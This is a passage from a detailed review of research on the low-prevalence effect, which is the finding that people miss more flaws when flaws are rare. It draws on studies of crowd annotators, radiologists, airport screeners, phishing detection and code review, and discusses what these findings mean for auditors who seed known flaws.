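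Incentives may explain why such a modest change in overall prevalence mattered. Prizes depended only on the scored images, so annotators had a reason to choose a criterion that suited those images, even if most of the images they saw were different. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a change in how common annotators thought blasts were. But an audit that judges reviewers by seeds alone creates the same incentive. If every seed is a flaw, a reviewer can get a perfect score by flagging everything.

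#### When more reviewers make matters worse

Labelling companies usually collect several answers for each image and take the majority. To test whether this removes the low-prevalence effect, Epping and colleagues reanalysed data that Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues published in 2021 in *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making*. In that experiment, students classified 300 images of blood cells. The researchers told them the prevalence before each block but gave no feedback in the main part.

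At a prevalence of 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts, and majority votes of seven students missed more. At 25%, 50% and 75%, majority votes missed fewer than individuals did.

The arithmetic is simple if every reviewer has the same chance p of catching a flaw and they decide independently. A majority of three catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when it is below. With seven reviewers who each miss 40% of flaws, the majority misses 29%. If each misses 60%, the majority misses 71%. A low enough prevalence can push individual reviewers over the halfway mark, and from then on each extra reviewer adds to the misses. Real reviewers also tend to miss the same difficult flaws, so they gain less from voting than the formula suggests.

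#### Recalibrating individuals and crowds

Half the annotators on DiagnosUs gave yes-or-no answers, and the rest used a slider to say how likely it was that the image showed a blast. Epping and colleagues then tried to correct these probabilities. They replaced each stated probability p with a new one, f, according to

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

β moves all the probabilities up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. The researchers estimated the best α and β for each annotator from the scored images, whose answers were known. They also averaged nine annotators' probabilities for each image and, in one version, applied the same correction again to the averages. They classified an image as a blast if the final probability was above 50%.

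The results below are for the condition in which 20% of the scored images were blasts.

| Labels | Individual miss rate | Miss rate of crowds of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 35–40% | 28% |
| Stated probabilities | 35–40% | Well below 28% |
| Probabilities recalibrated for each annotator | 58% | About 55% |
| The same, recalibrated again after averaging | – | About 9% |

Correcting annotators individually made the low-prevalence effect worse, while correcting the crowd nearly removed it. Epping and colleagues attribute the first result to overcorrection, because each annotator saw too few scored images for a stable estimate. A simpler explanation may be that the correction made somewhat conservative annotators respond like ideal observers, who miss most rare targets when the evidence is weak. An annotator who misses 37.5% of blasts and wrongly flags 12.5% of other cells has a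 d′ of about 1.5. At a prevalence of 20%, an ideal observer with that d′ would miss 58% of blasts, the same share that annotators missed after individual correction.

Nine annotators together have much better evidence than any one of them, but averaging their estimates hides this. If each separately concludes that an image is 36% likely to be a blast, the average is still 36%, even though nine independent judgments together should support a higher probability. Among images with averages between 29% and 43%, roughly three-quarters were blasts. Raising 36% to 75% takes a β of about 1.7 if α is 1. The second correction made shifts of this kind, and only about 3% of the other cells ended up with a blast label.

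This method is attractive to an auditor because it reduces misses without making flaws more common. But it needs several reviewers to give probabilities for each item, and a set of items already known to be flawed or sound. If half the known items are flawed, the corrected probabilities will suit a stream with that same share of flaws, and will be too high for ordinary work unless the auditor adjusts β.

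Biased labels also affect AI systems trained on them. Image classifiers trained on the crowd's yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, not much better than the 28% missed in the labels.

### Which flaws share the benefit

The experiments agree that adding targets helps people find the original ones, but they differ on what happens to false alarms.

| Task | Prevalence without added targets | Prevalence with added targets | Feedback on added targets | Detection of original targets | False alarms |
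|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in imitation baggage | 2% | 16% | Yes | As good as at 50% prevalence | Rose |
| Letter T in visual noise | 4% | 44% | Yes | Probably rose | Probably rose |
| Imitation tumours | 4% | 44% | Yes | Probably rose | Nearly tripled |
| Letter T among Ls | 10% | 25% or 17% | Yes | Rose | No clear change |
| T and O, with eye-tracking | 20% | 40% | Yes | 68.0% to 75.6% | No clear change |
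| T and O, with and without feedback | 20% | 40% | For half the people | 68.7% to 74.4% | No clear change |
| Blood cells | 20% | 30% | Yes | Rose | Rose |

The blood cell comparison is between scored images with 20% and 50% blasts, and annotators got feedback on the scored images in both cases. False alarms rose most clearly where targets looked like harmless items. If the flaws a reviewer looks for are mostly matters of judgement, seeding will probably lead them to flag more sound items as well. If the flaws are unmistakable once found, seeding may change little except how many the reviewer finds.

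Seeding most helps people find flaws that closely match the seeds, though they don't have to be exact copies. The guns and knives in the 2007 bursts were not the same ones as in the rare stream, and a frequent tool helped people find a different, rare tool. But a frequent water bottle did not help them find a gun, and added Ts did not help students find Os. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* likewise reports that people searching for several types of target detect each type better the more common it is.

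When most seeds are of another kind, reviewers are probably most likely to miss vaguely defined flaws. In an experiment from *How did I miss that?*, people looked for particular objects and for anything in certain categories at the same time. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the particular objects. People still missed more of the category targets when both kinds were equally common, and the difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common. A reviewer told to look for invented citations and "anything else misleading" is in a similar position, and an auditor will find it much easier to write seeds for the invented citations.

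It is unclear which flaws in a document count as the same type. T and O were chosen to have no visual features in common, and Becker and colleagues think a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might help people find weapons in general. In text, guidance may depend more on where a flaw tends to be than on what it looks like. If all the seeds were in the reference list, a reviewer could learn to check there first and would then be more likely to find natural errors there, even of another kind. This is a guess, because no one in these experiments read documents.

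Uneven benefits also distort an overall miss rate. Suppose an auditor had seeded the two-letter search in the fourth of Becker's experiments, making 80% of the seeds one letter and 20% the other. If people found the seeds as often as original targets of the same type, the auditor would have measured a miss rate of about 23%. People missed 25.6% of the original targets in the seeded block and 31.3% in the block without seeds. The first figure is nearly three percentage points above the auditor's because the originals were half Ts and half Os, and an auditor could remove that difference by weighting the seeds to match the natural mix of flaws. Weighting would not remove the other roughly six points, which come from the change in how people searched.

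## Screeners, clinicians and inspectors at work

Most participants in those experiments were students or online volunteers, and their misses harmed no one. Radiologists and airport officers have more practice and far more reason to care about a miss, so they might resist the low-prevalence effect. This is hard to test because clinicians don't know which cancers everyone missed, at least until years later. Researchers therefore usually add cases with a known diagnosis, which raises prevalence.

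### Known cancers in a working clinic

The nine-month study of breast screening avoided this problem by adding cases very slowly. Evans and colleagues chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 from women who showed no sign of it for at least two years afterwards. They gave the images false names and records and slipped them into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where 14 radiologists read them without knowing which cases had been added. The share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

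| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the difference in false alarms could be. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible to trained readers, since all six laboratory readers found the same seven and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

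The rates imply that the criterion, c, was about 0.44 higher in the clinic than in the laboratory, and that d′ was 1.4 rather than 1.8. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms should have fallen to about 10%, or five healthy women, as misses rose from 12% to 30%. The radiologists flagged ten healthy women in the clinic, or 20%. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but the radiologists may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic as well as requiring more evidence.

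The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient depends on them. The consequences of a false alarm are a better rival explanation. Flagging a healthy woman in the clinic means more tests and worry for her, while a false alarm in the laboratory affects no patient, so even an ideal observer would flag more cases there. The study can't separate this effect from that of prevalence. A cleaner comparison would be hard to arrange, since clinicians would notice at once if a tenth of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would need thousands of healthy cases.

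Another comparison seems to show the opposite. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with new ones. The set contained more cancers than a clinic would see. On average the radiologists performed better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. But the performance measure combined misses and false alarms, so fewer false alarms in the clinic could have outweighed more misses. The comparison would also have favoured the clinic if many of the cancers were in the set because a clinic had found them. Evans and colleagues avoided that bias by having every case read afresh.

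Their clinic figure is a miss rate for inserted cancers at close to natural prevalence, which is what an auditor would want, so it needs little correction for prevalence. The radiologists also got little feedback, because they learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. They found 35 of the cancers and flagged about 10 of the healthy women, so each radiologist received roughly three notices in nine months, none about a missed cancer. Inserting 50 healthy cases also let the researchers measure false alarms, which an audit that inserts only flaws can't do.

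With only 50 inserted cancers, the estimate is imprecise. Missing 15 of them is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The result also depends on which cancers the researchers inserted. They chose a range of tumour types and difficulties, including some images that earlier readers had passed as healthy, so the clinic's miss rate for its usual patients could be higher or lower than 30%. The choice of cases doesn't create this problem for the comparison with the laboratory, because both used the same cases.

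Cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical smears, show a similar effect. One group in Boston and another in South Wales judged photographs of cells when half were abnormal and again when only 2% or 5% were. This was an experiment rather than ordinary work, so the consequences of a false alarm did not change with prevalence. The next table shows their results on the logarithmic scale used earlier for laboratory searches.

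| Task | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses at low prevalence | Fall in z(hit rate) per unit of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 1% | 12% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Cervical cells, Boston, 2% or 5% | 17% | 30% | 0.11–0.15 |
| Cervical cells, South Wales, 2% or 5% | 27% | 42% | 0.11–0.14 |

Volunteers who searched for tools in the laboratory had a rate of about 0.2. Professionals seem to be somewhat less affected, but three estimates are too few to be sure, and the mammogram figure reflects differences in setting as well as prevalence. At the professionals' rates of 0.11 to 0.15, a reviewer who misses 20% of flaws at a prevalence of 5.5% would miss about 28% to 32% at a prevalence of 0.5%, compared with 36% at the laboratory rate.

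Readers may also adjust within a session. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes research in which radiologists became better at clearing healthy cases as a session went on. The researchers suggest that radiologists start out primed to find cancer and become less so after a long run of healthy images. If so, inserted flaws could be easier to catch early in a batch than late, and an auditor should spread them throughout.

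### Accuracy scores that hide a criterion shift

Radiologists had looked for a prevalence effect before the 2005 baggage experiment, and the best-known attempt found none. In 2003 David Gur and his colleagues reported a study in which 14 readers examined chest images, at five levels of prevalence, for lung nodules, collapsed lungs and interstitial disease, which affects the tissue around the air sacs. They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a plot of the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area did not change detectably with prevalence.

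The area under the ROC curve may not reflect a large change in the miss rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose a radiologist rates eight X-rays from 0 to 100 and recalls every patient rated above 50. Four patients with disease get 90, 75, 55 and 40, and four healthy patients get 60, 35, 30 and 20. The patient with disease has the higher rating in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the area is 0.875. The radiologist misses one of the four patients with disease and recalls one of the four healthy patients.

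If disease becomes rare and the radiologist lowers every rating by 20, the patients stay in the same order, so the area is still 0.875. But the radiologist now misses two of the four diseased patients and recalls no healthy ones. The area doesn't depend on the reader's threshold, which *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer* presents as an advantage. It is an advantage for comparing two scanners, but the number of missed cases depends on the threshold as well as on how well the reader tells diseased patients from healthy ones.

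If low prevalence makes readers stop searching early, the area under the ROC curve should fall, because a nodule that a reader never looks at will get a low rating. The 2003 result is therefore some evidence that those readers searched about equally well at all five prevalence levels.

*The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007), a later analysis of the same readings, did find a shift. It compared readers' ratings of how confident they were that an abnormality was present. The ratings were higher when the abnormality was rarer, and they rose at much the same rate for diseased and healthy cases, which leaves the area unchanged, as in the example. But the higher ratings mean that readers leaned towards "present" when disease was rare, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

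This looks more like prevalence-induced concept change, which is more likely without feedback, and studies of this kind rarely tell readers whether they were right. Readers may also spread their ratings over the whole scale, so that a doubtful shadow gets a higher rating when there are few clear nodules to compare it with. Ratings could then rise without changing which patients the reader would recall, which is the decision that matters to a patient.

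Telling radiologists what to expect seems to have the opposite effect. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice, 15 of which were abnormal. One group was told to expect 9 abnormal images and later 15, while another was told to expect 15 and then 22. These expectations again had no significant effect on the area under the curve.

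The radiologists' behaviour did change. *Can prevalence expectations drive radiologists behavior* reports that they looked at normal images for longer, and at more points within them, when they expected more disease. In one group, confidence ratings for normal images also rose. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists searched a set of 47 chest X-rays for signs of malignancy, with clinical histories that made disease seem more or less likely. As the title indicates, they reported more disease when they expected more.

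These experiments changed only the expected prevalence and kept the images the same, so differences between patients can't explain the results. The results support the idea that people respond to the prevalence they believe in. However, the expected prevalences in the eye-tracking work ranged from 30% to 73%, far above those in screening. Radiologists who search a little less at 30% than at 50% might search much less at 0.3%, or they might already be searching almost as little as they are willing to.

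### When the cases change with prevalence

Comparing ordinary records from places with different prevalences is cheaper than running any of these experiments, but the results are much harder to interpret. Kundel (2000), in *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, surveyed 12 studies of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, with prevalences from about 1 to 476 cancers per 1,000 people. Measured d′ was 3.9 at low prevalence and 1.4 at high prevalence. At face value, these figures mean that radiologists were far better at telling cancer from healthy tissue when cancer was rare.

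Kundel proposed that a stricter criterion produced this pattern, given the same unequal spreads that Wolfe reports for radiology and baggage screening. With those spreads, measured d′ rises by 0.4 for every drop of 1 in z(false alarm rate).

This can explain only part of the difference. If radiologists cut their false alarm rate from 30% to 1%, z(false alarm rate) falls by 1.8 and measured d′ rises by about 0.7, but the surveyed d′ values differ by 2.5. A false alarm rate of 50% would have to fall to about one in five billion to produce a difference that large. The studies must have differed in other ways, most likely in their patients.

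Where disease is common, doctors have often referred the people being tested because of symptoms. Their tumours may be larger and easier to see, and those without cancer may have other illnesses that resemble it. Both the miss rate and the false alarm rate can therefore vary with prevalence even if readers behave the same way at every prevalence.

Mariska Leeflang and her colleagues looked for links between prevalence and accuracy in 2013, using 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In about a third of them, the hit rate or the false alarm rate changed significantly with prevalence. False alarms tended to be more frequent where disease was more common, but the hit rate had no consistent trend. A looser criterion at high prevalence would have raised both rates. The team thought differences in the mix of patients were a likely cause. Some diagnostic tests have no human reader, so the psychology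 of search can't be the general explanation.

The same thing can happen to a reviewer of documents. Suppose a reviewer always misses 5% of obvious flaws and 50% of subtle ones. A set of 1,000 drafts contains 80 obvious flaws and 20 subtle ones, each in a different draft, so the reviewer misses 14 of the 100. The writers then improve, and the next 1,000 drafts contain 5 obvious flaws and 15 subtle ones. The reviewer now misses about 8 of the 20. Prevalence has fallen from 10% to 2% and the miss rate has risen from 14% to 39%, although the reviewer has not changed.

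Better training in spotting subtle flaws would help more than inserting flaws, but someone looking at those two periods would probably diagnose a low-prevalence effect and might try inserting them. To tell whether flaws are missed because they are rare or because they are subtle, an auditor has to use the same flaws and change only how often they appear, as Evans and colleagues did.

### From production lines to airport scanners

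Factory records have the same weakness, because a badly adjusted machine may produce both more faults and more obvious ones. Experimenters can avoid it by preparing batches with known faults. Douglas Harris reported in 1968 that inspectors were less accurate when the defect rate was lower. Fox and Haslegrave found in 1969 that inspectors detected faults more efficiently when faults were more likely. But inspectors on a production line often can't control how long each item stays in view, so some of their misses may be lapses of attention like those in the older vigilance research.

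Airports now insert artificial threats on a very large scale. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to remarks the psychologist Donald Broadbent made in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

In 2013 Wolfe and his colleagues reported tests of 125 newly trained officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The officers searched simulated bags and found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. Only the high-prevalence bags came with feedback, which may have contributed to the difference. Because the officers were new, the experiment can't show whether years of searching mostly harmless luggage make the effect stronger or weaker.

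Many airports use Threat Image Projection (TIP) to insert fictional threats, adding a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other forbidden object to the image of a real passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, puts the usual rate at 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If not, officers search the bag. Some systems also display a message when a screener misses a fictional threat.

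Airports use TIP to measure screeners and to change how they work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that TIP raises the prevalence of threats and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. An airport that never switches TIP off doesn't have to estimate what screeners would do without it, because they ordinarily work with inserted threats.

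The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes a similar rule at the TSA, where managers check the scores every month. The system usually records only hits and misses. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarm rates because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. A screener's hit rate could therefore rise because they have become better at spotting threats or only because they have become more willing to report one.

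### Threat images compared with smuggled ones

Buser and colleagues had unusually good data for checking whether TIP scores reflect the detection of real objects. They obtained four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million fictional threats and 728 screeners. The airport had also run nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people went through its checkpoints with real forbidden items in their bags.

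Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the smuggled item, which would raise a screener's detection rate from 79% to about 85%. Buser and colleagues cite a less encouraging earlier study, which found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

Threat image projection (TIP) scores overestimated how many real threats screeners would find. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, while their average TIP hit rate rose over the four years to around 90% or more. An airport that relied on the TIP figure might expect to miss one item in ten when it was missing about one in five.

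The low-prevalence effect is probably not the main reason for this gap, because the smuggled and fictional items appeared in the same stream, with fictional threats in about 2.9% of bags. The more likely reason is that fictional threats were easier to spot. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic, and a gun that extends past the outline of a suitcase is easy to recognize as fake. Other research found visible flaws in only about one image in six, and these flaws had a small effect on detection.

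Some of the improvement over four years could also have come from screeners recognising old images, although better training or experience would look the same in the records. The airport's two image libraries each held about 1,000 images, four for every object, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. A screener saw an average of 345 fictional threats every six months.

The rising scores also made it harder to tell screeners apart. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 fictional threats per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six, because by then almost everyone was scoring near the top. A reliability of 0.9, which is advisable when a score can affect someone's job, required 357 threats at first and 728 at the end. If 2.9% of bags contain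 a fictional threat, a screener has to examine about 25,000 bags to see 728.

The choice of images can also raise or lower the average score. According to GAO, TSA staff may replace images that nearly everyone detects and reconsider those that people often miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. This makes sense for training, but if managers keep removing the easiest and hardest images, the average hit rate partly reflects their idea of a fair test. An auditor who discards inserted errors that every reviewer missed would have the same problem, and could be losing the most informative ones.

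None of this shows how much TIP helps screeners find real threats. An airport would have to run covert tests with the system on and with it off to measure that. GAO reports that software problems forced some US airports to turn TIP off for long periods between 2009 and 2012. Comparing covert tests at those airports with tests elsewhere might have indicated TIP's effect, but the results of the TSA's covert tests are classified. The TSA also decided in 2015 that earlier results from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and probably too favourable.

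The screener miss rates that have become public are high. Police Magazine (2007) reported that screeners failed to stop people carrying bomb materials in 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles and in 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners and compares it with those of volunteers searching for rare targets.

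The results of covert checkpoint tests are a reason to worry about checkpoints, but they don't measure the low-prevalence effect. A test can fail because an officer overlooked something on an X-ray, but also because of a poor pat-down, a machine that can't detect the material or a gap in procedure. GAO notes that government testers in 2015 set out to probe the limits of the whole security system, including its technology. Testers looking for weaknesses will also choose harder cases than a random sample would contain.

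### Kinds of target that almost never appear

Real threats are so rare that no airport could observe how detection changes with their frequency. The luggage-scanning phone game mentioned earlier offers a rough substitute because its players have made so many searches. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92). According to the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers had data from about 200 million searches and have since replicated the result several times.

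Players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. The relationship is logarithmic, as in the laboratory experiments, but the drop is far larger. At the laboratory rate of 0.2 per unit of log odds, going from 1% to 0.15% would reduce detection from 92% only to about 85%, and even going from 3% to 0.1% would reduce it only to about 76%. Players' unfamiliarity with the rarest items may account for much of the difference, and they also had little at stake.

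The game data raise a problem that overall prevalence doesn't show. Mitroff and Biggs point out that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show an architectural distortion, one sign of it. A radiologist may be used to finding cancer but have very little recent practice at finding it in that form.

TIP doesn't fully solve this problem for airports. In one of the libraries that Buser and colleagues describe, about 650 of the roughly 1,000 images showed bombs, about 150 showed guns, about 150 showed knives and only 52 showed anything else. If the system chose images evenly and inserted one into 2.9% of bags, a screener would see a bomb in almost 2% of bags and one of the other objects in about 0.15%. In the covert tests, the odds of screeners finding one of these other objects were about half the odds of them finding a gun.

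Rarity can't be the only reason, because the odds for knives were just as low and knives were at least about as common as guns in both libraries. A thin blade is hard to see edge-on. But an auditor who plants ten kinds of flaw in equal numbers at a total rate of 5% shows reviewers each kind only once in every 200 items. Reviewers could then miss most of the flaws of one kind while the overall miss rate looks reassuring, and the auditor might not notice because there are so few examples of each.

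## Reviewing text, code and arguments

Screeners and radiologists look at images, whereas people who review reports, code or AI outputs mostly read. The theories of the low-prevalence effect could apply to both. An ideal observer needs only an impression of how suspicious each item is, and Lijo's model of checking time is about written drafts. But people may search for a false statement in a report differently from how they search for a knife in a suitcase.

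The most direct evidence comes from experiments that varied how many emails or headlines were deceptive. Experiments with code reviewers are less direct because they changed what reviewers expected to find but not the code itself. Records of real code reviews are weaker evidence still, because they show only which kinds of review tended to miss flaws.

### Deceptive emails

A phishing email poses as a message from someone trustworthy to steal a password or install malicious software. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated clerical job handling 300 emails that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell with the logarithm of prevalence, much as it does in visual search.

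The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). Each participant in the 1% group faced three attacks among 300 emails, so if the groups were equal in size, the whole group faced about 33. That is enough to detect a large difference, but not to measure a miss rate precisely or to distinguish a logarithmic curve from other curves that steepen at low prevalence.

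Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox": as filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain. Filters can still reduce the number of successful attacks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails are attacks and a reader misses 20% of them, so 20 succeed. A filter then removes 90 of the attacks. If z(hit rate) falls by 0.2 for each unit drop in the log odds of an attack, as in the laboratory searches for tools, the reader's miss rate rises to about 35%, and three or four attacks succeed. Even if the reader missed all ten, fewer would succeed than before. But it would be a mistake to assume that the reader still catches 80% and expect only two to succeed.

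A later attempt to replicate the effect failed. Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails, and more of them, with 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% phishing. Miss rates, sensitivity and the criterion did not differ significantly between the groups. At 1%, people see so few phishing emails that noise could easily hide a real effect, and Wei did not account for participants' fluency in English. Still, the result is a reason not to rely heavily on the earlier experiment with 33 students.

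Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, ran three experiments that varied how many emails people received, how many were phishing, or both. When phishing was rare, people classified emails less accurately and their sensitivity (d′) fell, whereas in visual search d′ usually stays about the same. Perhaps people read each email less carefully when they saw little phishing. However, they detected phishing at close to chance levels throughout, although they were confident and thought the task easy. Their sensitivity therefore fell from poor to slightly worse, and the effect may not carry over to skilled reviewers.

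A fall in sensitivity (d′) would make a seeded miss rate more misleading. In the earlier example, an increase of 0.5 in c raised the miss rate from 20% to about 37%. If d′ also dropped from 2 to 1.7, the miss rate would reach about 42%.

#### After the training stops

Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) studied whether the prevalence of phishing emails in training affects how people classify emails afterwards. Participants first took a test in which 20% of the emails were phishing, then trained on a set with 25%, 50% or 75% phishing, and finally took a test with new emails, again with 20% phishing. People who had seen more phishing in training caught more of it in the final test, but also flagged more genuine emails as phishing.

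Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024), in *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, analysed results from nearly 600 people who each trained on 40 emails, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. After training, the criterion was slightly stricter than before in the 25% group and looser in the other two. The change in d′ did not depend reliably on the share of phishing. People's confidence in their answers rose in the 50% and 75% groups and fell in the 25% group.

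Everyone took the final test at the same prevalence, so the differences must come from what people had seen earlier, as Colquhoun and Baddeley suggested for people trained with frequent signals. People in this line of research were told whether their answers were right, and the effect of earlier experience could be weaker without that feedback. In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) compared this simple feedback with a more detailed kind.

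Everyone in the 2024 analysis gained a point for each right answer, and about half also lost a point for each wrong one. The penalty made no reliable difference, and Singh and colleagues concluded that punishing mistakes doesn't improve detection. But an ideal observer would not have changed its criterion either, because the penalty applied equally to misses and false alarms. A penalty for misses alone might well have made people flag more.

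### False headlines

The evidence on news headlines is harder to interpret. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024), 2,735 people in the United States rated the accuracy of headlines. The share of false headlines was 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83%. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less.

It is less clear whether they judged individual headlines more harshly. Altay and colleagues' 2023 preprint had "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment" in its title, but they changed this to "Fuels Overconfidence" for publication. If readers were more sceptical when false news was common, they would accept more falsehoods when it was rare, which is the low-prevalence effect. The change of title suggests that the evidence for greater scepticism was weak.

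The effect also had little chance to appear in these experiments. Participants made 49,158 ratings, or about 18 each, far fewer than the hundreds of displays in a typical search experiment. People in the 17% group therefore saw about three false headlines, and flaws in ordinary review are usually much rarer than 17%. In a smaller experiment, 189 people saw either many or few implausible headlines, and this did not affect how much they believed unrelated ones.

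*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 people. On average, people were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, so they erred towards doubt. If the experiments contained more false news than people normally see, that may have caused some of the doubt, and people may be more trusting of the news they read in daily life.

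Headlines contain claims but rarely arguments. The research proposals that Levari and colleagues used are closer to arguments, and with those the effect was reversed.

### Telling code reviewers what to expect

Before adding new code to a program, software teams usually have another developer review it. Reviewers seldom discuss security. *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. If developers miss such flaws partly because they don't expect any, reminding them to look should help.

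*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 150 people, most of them software engineers. Each reviewed the same 160 lines of code that registers users on a website. The code had two security flaws: it could write users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the data leak | Found the outdated method |
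|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a short checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

In a study by Braz and colleagues, security instructions raised the share of flaws found from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as many. This is a very large effect for one instruction, and checklists added little to it. Braz and colleagues describe people who received the instructions as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

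Among people who had received no security instructions, those who missed the data leak most often said they had been concentrating on other things, such as how the code was organised. Those who missed the outdated method most often said they didn't know enough. One person assumed somebody else would do a separate security check.

The instruction raised the expected number of flaws and also told people which kind to look for, like telling a screener who has been looking for water bottles to look for knives. Braz and colleagues analysed whether people found the two flaws but not how often they raised false alarms, so the results don't show whether the instruction raised sensitivity or loosened the criterion.

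Advance information can raise sensitivity. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 749 people rated how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who received a full briefing rated false claims 2.80 on average, compared with 3.03 for those who received none. Average ratings of true claims were almost identical, at 5.08 or 5.09. If the briefing had only made people more suspicious, ratings of true claims should have fallen too.

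#### A second look after a warning

In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, 146 participants each reviewed code with one of two security flaws. One was SQL injection, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker enter database commands through a form. The other let employees enter a negative number when buying extra days of holiday, so the company would pay them instead of charging them. In the first review, 52 of 80 people found the SQL injection and 14 of 66 found the negative-number flaw.

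The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, as did 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative-number flaw. Nobody looked again without a warning, so some of these 20 people might have found the flaw just by reading the code a second time. But many of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security.

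Someone who knows that a flaw is present is in the same position as a searcher at 100% prevalence. Even so, 60 of the 146 never found it, and higher prevalence could not have helped them. Eight people who missed the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the code for the flaw they were looking for.

#### Comments from an earlier reviewer

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) studied how seeing that someone has already found a bug affects code reviewers. They had 85 developers review code with three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

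In one version of the experiment, the comment pointed out that the code failed to check for a missing input value, a problem that developers rarely look for. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 13 found the other bug of this type, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not. In the other version, the comment pointed out a type of bug that developers normally look for, and it made no detectable difference.

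Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments remind reviewers of neglected problems without distracting them from others. They had strong evidence for the first claim but not the second. In the first version, 67% of the people who saw the comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 82% of the people who didn't see it. So few people took part that this difference could be real or due to chance. Becker and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added letters to a visual search.

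In all three code-review experiments, each developer reviewed a single code change, so none of the experiments varied how common flaws were. They show that expectations strongly affect what reviewers find, but they do not show how the miss rate would change if the share of flawed code fell from 5% to 0.5%. None of this evidence comes from proofreading or from checking mathematical proofs.

### Security flaws that escaped review

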